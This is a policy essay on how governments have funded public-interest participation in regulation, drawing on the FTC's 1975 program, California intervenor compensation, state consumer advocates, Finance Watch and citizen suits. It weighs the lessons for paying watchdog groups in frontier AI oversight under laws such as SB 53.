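The outnumbered side doesn't always lose. In *Public Interest Regulation*, Croley (2000) examines three major initiatives, on air pollution, tobacco and national banks, that are hard to explain with theories of interest-group power. He argues that officials' convictions and the procedures they follow can let an agency serve the wider public despite well-funded opposition. Because he selected the three cases, they can show that this happens, but not how often.

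### The Federal Trade Commission's experiment

In 1975 Congress allowed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, to pay groups that took part when it wrote rules for an industry. To qualify, a group had to represent an interest that would otherwise go unheard and that the FTC needed to hear to reach a fair decision. The group also had to be unable to afford to take part without the money. The payments came from the FTC's budget and could cover lawyers, expert witnesses and research.

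In *Funding Public Participation In Agency Proceedings*, Boyer evaluated the FTC's program up to January 1979. By then the agency had authorized $1.8 million for 17 rulemakings, ranging from $2,070 for one on prescription drugs to $325,690 for one on advertising to children. Boyer used agency records, interviews and observations of hearings, and surveyed witnesses in seven of the rulemakings.

The money did little to change who testified. Consumers and consumer groups supplied about 17% of the witnesses in the seven rulemakings, and only 6% of those who answered the survey expected a consumer group to cover their costs. The paid lawyers made more difference. They took almost no part in the preliminary stage, where industry filed 104 of 107 motions, but at the hearings they were often more experienced than the FTC's attorneys and asked questions that those attorneys had missed. With their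 help, witnesses for and against the rules faced about the same amount of cross-examination.

The groups were also useful when the FTC changed its position. In the rulemakings on funeral homes and hearing aids, new attorneys took over after the hearings and recommended much weaker rules. The funded groups knew the evidence well enough to keep arguing for the original ones. Boyer thought a group that joined at that point could hardly have mastered the record in time. Ayres and Braithwaite later wanted third parties to play a similar role in guarding against capture, although Boyer doesn't report that anyone had captured the new attorneys, who were less committed to the rules and more sensitive to the political mood.

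Paying several groups also produced useful disagreement. In an FTC rulemaking about bans on advertising eyeglass prices, a California group surveyed consumers and concluded that they would make good use of price advertisements. Another group studied Arizona, where such advertising was already legal, and found almost none of it and little price competition. A third group then challenged the Arizona research in cross-examination. This disagreement tested the FTC's proposal much better than agreement among the three groups would have.

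Nobody could show that the funded groups changed the final rules. Only one of the seven rules was finished when Boyer stopped collecting data, and he saw no objective way to separate one participant's influence from everyone else's. FTC commissioners generally praised the program. Staff rated particular contributions anywhere from "terrific" to "fairly worthless", and their opinions of unpaid participants' contributions varied roughly as much.

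The way the FTC distributed the money caused more trouble. Eight groups received about 65% of it. The FTC favored applicants with expertise and a good record, so groups that had won money before were more likely to win it again. Boyer traced the problem to the law, which never settled whether the program was meant to buy competent work or bring in ordinary people. Even the successful groups found the work a strain, and two told Boyer they would not take part again, partly because it disrupted their fundraising.

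At first, the bureau that wrote the proposed rules also decided which groups to pay. It refused to fund an economic study by the Center for Auto Safety because the study would probably duplicate the bureau's own evidence. The center replied that it hadn't seen that evidence and so couldn't show that its study would differ. They settled the dispute informally, but groups could face the same problem in AI oversight, because most of the authorities' files are secret.

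By 1979 the FTC had made powerful enemies. A newspaper columnist called the program a "slush fund", and senators complained that the money went to groups that supported the FTC's proposals. This was to be expected of groups that existed to argue for consumers, but the FTC couldn't point to a rule that the funding had improved. In 1980 Congress limited each group to $75,000 per rulemaking and $50,000 a year, and reserved a quarter of the fund for small businesses. The *Federal Trade Commission Act Amendments of 1994* repealed the FTC's power to pay participants.

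Other federal agencies had similar programs. Tobias (1986), in *Great Expectations and Mismatched Compensation*, studied one at the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which paid participants for nine years. But according to testimony published by FERC (2021), the federal energy regulator, the movement to pay participants faded as quickly as it had begun, and Congress never passed a general policy on it.

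### California's awards

California has applied a similar idea to utility regulation for more than 40 years. Under its intervenor compensation program, groups that take part in cases at the California Public Utilities Commission (intervenors) can claim their costs afterward. A group must show that it made a substantial contribution to the decision and that taking part without payment would have been a significant financial hardship. The utility pays the award and recovers it through customers' bills, so the program doesn't depend on an annual vote in the legislature.

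The Utility Reform Network (TURN) receives the most. An Orange County Register article reposted by TURN reports that the group requested $26.4 million between 2020 and early 2024 and was awarded $24.8 million, or roughly $6 million a year. Its 12 attorneys and five policy analysts work on about 100 cases in a typical year. TURN's *The Big Four California Investor Owned Utilities Spent Over $21.8Million on Lobbying* reports that four utilities spent more than $21.8 million on lobbying in 2024, although that total includes some legal costs. The utilities still outspend TURN, but it can afford to have specialists take part consistently.

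The program also produces better evidence of influence than Boyer had, because a group must show where the decision reflects its arguments and the commission checks the claim. In one case, the utility PG&E asked to raise the limits on some of its spending for 2025 and 2026. TURN argued that PG&E had overestimated growth in demand and proposed assuming 1% a year. The CPUC adopted that figure, cut the limits by more than $1.2 billion, and marked TURN's account of its contribution "Verified". Customers didn't necessarily save that much, since a utility that expects a cut has a reason to ask for too much. The commission's staff might also have found the overestimate without TURN.

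But the money arrives late. State law generally gives the commission 75 days to decide on a claim. CPUC's *Intervenor Compensation Requests* (2026) lists claims from October 2024 that were still pending on 3 August 2026, almost 22 months later. One small organization, the Green Power Institute, had at least five claims outstanding from the winter of 2024–25, worth about $770,000. A group that took on four cases a year at $500,000 each and waited two years for payment would need $4 million from other sources to keep going, even if it won every claim.

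Under California's separate program for insurance, the insurer generally pays when a group challenges its proposed rates. Araullo's *Consumer Watchdog received 97% of California intervenor fees in 2025, data shows* reports that the group received about $1.43 million that year, which was 97% of everything the Department of Insurance awarded in 2025 and more than twice the group's 2024 total. The program came under scrutiny as insurers pulled back from areas prone to wildfires. Insurance Journal's *Consumer Group Got $1.4M Intervening in California Rate Filings, CDI Says* (2026) reports that the state's insurance commissioner has proposed changes.

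Consumer Watchdog (2026) puts the public's savings from its 2025 cases at $2.35 billion, with fees of about six cents for every $100 saved. In one case, a home insurer asked for a 13.7% increase and settled for 7.33%, and the group counted $30 million in savings against a fee of $29,572.50. These figures have the same weakness as TURN's, because the department reviews rates too and might have cut them anyway. They also leave out the possible cost to people whose insurer stopped offering policies.

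A 97% share would worry Ayres and Braithwaite, who relied on rival groups to keep each other honest. A new group would have to build expertise and cover its own costs for a year or two before its first award. The FTC's program also favored established groups, although it could pay in advance. Rewarding good work seems to produce a few very experienced groups that are hard to replace.

### State consumer advocates

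Most American states instead created a public office to argue for utility customers. According to Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2013), in *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy*, 33 states have done so since 1970. These consumer advocates see everything a utility files in a rate case, can call their own witnesses, sometimes negotiate with the utility directly, and can appeal the regulator's decision in court. Although they are public officials, they come close to having the three rights of tripartism. In 2009, the average office had 10 to 15 staff and a budget of $1 million to $2 million.

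Fremeth and his co-authors compared 1,349 rate reviews of 186 electric utilities between 1980 and 2007. In each review, the state commission decides how much profit a utility may earn on its shareholders' investment, and the average was 13.5%. In states with an advocate, commissions allowed 0.45 percentage points less, which reduced the average utility's operating income by about $7.9 million, or 3.7%. Utilities there were also 14 percentage points less likely to have a rate review in a given year, probably because they put off asking for increases that someone would contest. *Interest Group Representation in Administrative Institutions*, an earlier study of advocates and elected commissioners by Holburn and Spiller, reached similar conclusions.

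In 2006 the Illinois utility Commonwealth Edison wanted a return of 11%. The state's Citizens Utility Board hired an expert who used a different method and arrived at a much lower figure. The state commission's own staff recommended 10.19%, so most of the reduction would probably have happened without the board, but the commission went slightly lower than its staff, to 10.045%.

States didn't adopt advocates at random, which makes the effect harder to measure. *Consumer capture of regulatory institutions* found that Democratic governments were more likely to create advocates when they were unsure of re-election, apparently to protect consumers from whoever came next. Such states might have cut utilities' profits anyway. Fremeth and colleagues dealt with this by controlling for lasting differences between states and using a statistical technique meant to isolate the advocate's effect. But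 controlling for those differences makes the estimate depend heavily on states that gained an advocate during the period. At most 17 states did, 13 of them by 1984, when interest rates and energy costs were changing fast. The result is still the strongest in this literature, though I would not put much weight on the exact size of the estimate.

 

Lower utility profits move money from shareholders to customers, and a return set too low could discourage a utility from maintaining its network. Advocates also shifted costs between customers. RMI, an energy research organization, cites an estimate that changes in how rates were divided saved the average household $42 a year, or 3.6% of its bill, in some states with advocates. Businesses presumably paid part of that. Where nobody has the job of speaking for households, costs can shift onto them instead. In Ontario, large industrial and commercial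 customers dominated consumer representation, according to Ivey Business School's *Consumer Advocacy in Ontario's Energy Sector* (2016).

Fremeth and colleagues knew of no state that had abolished its office, and several states had given theirs more power. These offices are harder to attack than a grant program whose results nobody could measure, because they appear in every rate case and can point to smaller electricity bills.

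### Finance Watch

The European Union has directly funded a group to counter the banking lobby. After the 2008 financial crisis, members of the European Parliament writing new banking rules complained that they heard mostly from banks. Their appeal led to the founding of Finance Watch in Brussels in 2011, with consumer groups, unions and other nonprofits as members. It analyzes proposed financial laws and argues for the public interest.

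EU grants have supported Finance Watch since 2012. A 2017 law allowed grants to cover up to 60% of the costs of Finance Watch and a second group, Better Finance. It set aside up to €6 million for the two over four years, or up to €1.5 million a year. Corporate Europe Observatory had estimated in 2014 that the financial industry spent more than €120 million a year on lobbying in Brussels, about 80 times as much.

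No study has measured Finance Watch's effect on legislation as Fremeth and colleagues did for consumer advocates. The Commission's evaluation was favorable, but the Commission was also the funder. The EU acknowledged in the 2017 law that neither group had found stable, substantial funding independent of both the EU and the financial industry. So Finance Watch is independent of the banks but depends on institutions it tries to influence. It works on legislation and has no right to see a bank supervisor's files or challenge the supervisor's decisions.

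### Groups that enforce the law

Since the 1970s, most major American environmental laws have let private groups sue polluters. A group pays its own costs at first. If it wins, the court can make the polluter pay the group's legal fees, while any penalty goes to the US Treasury. These citizen suits work best under the Clean Water Act, because factories must regularly report what they discharge and the reports are public. A group can compare the reported figures with the limits in a factory's permit and find violations without entering the factory.

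Groups used this power most when official enforcement was weakest. When federal enforcement fell in the early 1980s, the Natural Resources Defense Council and others responded with a wave of suits. Ayres and Braithwaite would have predicted this response, but it also means that someone who simply compared places would find many suits where enforcement was weak and might wrongly blame the suits for the weakness. However, Langpap and Shimshack's *Private citizen suits and public enforcement* (2010) found evidence that private suits partly displaced official monitoring of water pollution.

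Lawsuits can also take many years. Environment Texas and the Sierra Club sued ExxonMobil in 2010 over illegal air pollution from its complex in Baytown, Texas, relying largely on the company's own records. They won a $14.25 million penalty, but the appeals lasted until 2025. A group living from grant to grant could hardly have sustained the case for that long.

Workplace safety offers a test of participation by people with firsthand knowledge. *Reforming the Workplace* (Rees, 1988) describes a California experiment in which the state stopped routine inspections at a few large construction sites and let committees of managers and workers do much of the inspecting. The members were already on the companies' payrolls, so the state didn't have to fund a group. Accident rates were lower than on comparable projects by the same companies. But these companies already had good safety records and had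 volunteered, so the results are weak evidence of what a committee could do at a careless firm.

Scholz's comparison of 34 states linked labor's involvement to less effective enforcement, but it measured involvement by complaints, which poor enforcement may have caused. Morantz's later study, *Coal Mine Safety* (2013), suggests another reason for caution. It compared union and nonunion coal mines in the United States from 1993 to 2010. Union mines had 14% to 32% fewer traumatic injuries and 29% to 83% fewer deaths, yet they reported more injuries overall. Morantz attributes this to union miners reporting minor injuries more fully. Any study that judges safety by total reported injuries could therefore make labor's involvement look harmful when it was saving lives.

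### Ways to pay for participation in AI

AI laws have so far given public-interest groups a limited role and little money, and SB 53 has nothing like intervenor compensation. Georgetown Law (2025) explored ways to involve more of the public in regulating the digital economy and its harms, such as manipulation by AI. But most concrete funding proposals for frontier AI concern evaluators. The experience of other industries suggests four ways to pay public-interest groups as well.

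| Method | Who controls it | How it could be cut or captured |
|---|---|---|
| Awards for useful contributions | The authority that judges the contribution | It could pay late or reject critics' claims; lawmakers could cap awards |
| Levy on developers | Lawmakers set the rate; a board divides the money | Developers could lobby for a lower rate or for seats on the board |
| Public advocate's office | Usually a governor, attorney general or legislature | A new government could cut its budget or appoint a friend of the industry |
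| Endowment | Trustees | Donors could choose the trustees, or the investments could lose value |

Awards reward results better than the other options. In AI, an authority could pay a watchdog when its allegation of a violation proved correct. The Midas Project, for example, alleged that risk tiers were missing from OpenAI's reports. But groups would then concentrate on breaches that are easy to prove from public documents, and a group that spent a year showing that a developer's tests were unreliable might get nothing. The authority would also be paying people to reveal what it had missed, so a separate body should decide the claims. Part of the money would have to come in advance, or only groups that were already rich could apply.

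A levy would bring in steadier money. A share of the pool Caroline Siegel-Singh has proposed for evaluators could go to public-interest groups. SB 53's large developers each have revenues above $500 million, so a levy of 0.1% of revenue on five of them would raise at least $2.5 million a year, more than the average consumer advocate's office had in 2009. Dividing the money would be harder than raising it. Ayres and Braithwaite's idea of giving citizens vouchers would keep officials and developers from choosing which groups get funded, although citizens might favor famous groups over competent ones.

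A public advocate has the best record, and as an official it could read confidential incident reports and unredacted safety documents, which private groups couldn't do unless the state released them to outsiders. City Energy Project (2022) describes how some states fund these offices from the state budget and others through a fee on utility bills, which seems safer. An office with a dozen staff and $2 million couldn't hire many people who understand frontier models, so it would need to pay evaluators for technical help. In California, the governor or attorney general would probably choose the head of the office, even though the state has a financial interest in AI companies. Letting a union or watchdog appeal when the advocate did nothing would provide some protection.

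An endowment would be the hardest kind of funding to cut. A group that spent 4% of its endowment each year would need $250 million to have an annual budget of $10 million, which is somewhat more than METR's in 2025. The OpenAI Foundation could provide that $250 million with 1% of the $25 billion it has promised to give away. A gift from the foundation would be safer as an endowment than as a grant, because the group would never have to ask for it again. This works only if the foundation has no say over the trustees and the money isn't in OpenAI shares. But the group would have little reason to listen to anyone, since neither members nor donors could withdraw their support.

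Wansley (2015), in *Virtuous Capture*, suggests that instead of funding public-interest groups, the government could strengthen businesses that would profit from good regulation and let them lobby for it. Subsidies for clean energy, for example, create companies with a reason to support a carbon tax. In AI, the obvious candidates are insurers and the verification companies that the FRONTIER Act would license. They could become a well-funded, permanent lobby for safety rules, but they would also lobby for rules that brought them customers, whether or not those rules made anyone safer.

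### What carries over to AI

Utility regulation is unusually well suited to paid participation. A company has to ask the commission for a higher price, the commission holds a formal hearing, and participants can see the evidence. The commission must then give reasons that a court can review, so TURN can point to the page of a decision that adopts its argument. By contrast, when the EU's AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents, there was no hearing to join and outsiders couldn't read the answers, so funding alone would only have helped a group write a better letter.

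The benefits are also harder to show. TURN can claim credit for a billion dollars, but a group that helped prevent an AI accident could rarely prove that the accident would otherwise have happened. The FTC's program had the same difficulty when senators asked what it had achieved. A mistake about a dangerous model may also be impossible to undo, whereas a commission that sets a price too high can correct it in the next review. A second opinion is therefore more valuable in AI, but a group would have to give it before the model is released, when secrecy is greatest.

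Some lessons apply even without hearings or prices. The FTC's paid lawyers and TURN's staff were useful because they stayed long enough to know the evidence as well as the companies did. Citizen suits worked where companies had to publish measurements that anyone could compare with a legal limit. Under SB 53, by contrast, companies write most of the limits themselves.

California could soon have proceedings that look more like utility cases. If legislators adopt the expert group's recommendations, the state will have to set baseline safety standards and decide which verifiers to license. Officials could do both in hearings, with published evidence and written reasons, and hear the most sensitive material in private. Groups could then claim awards much as TURN does. Decisions about a particular unreleased model would be harder to open to the public. For those, a public advocate with access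 to the confidential files would probably do more good than a larger grant to a group without that access.
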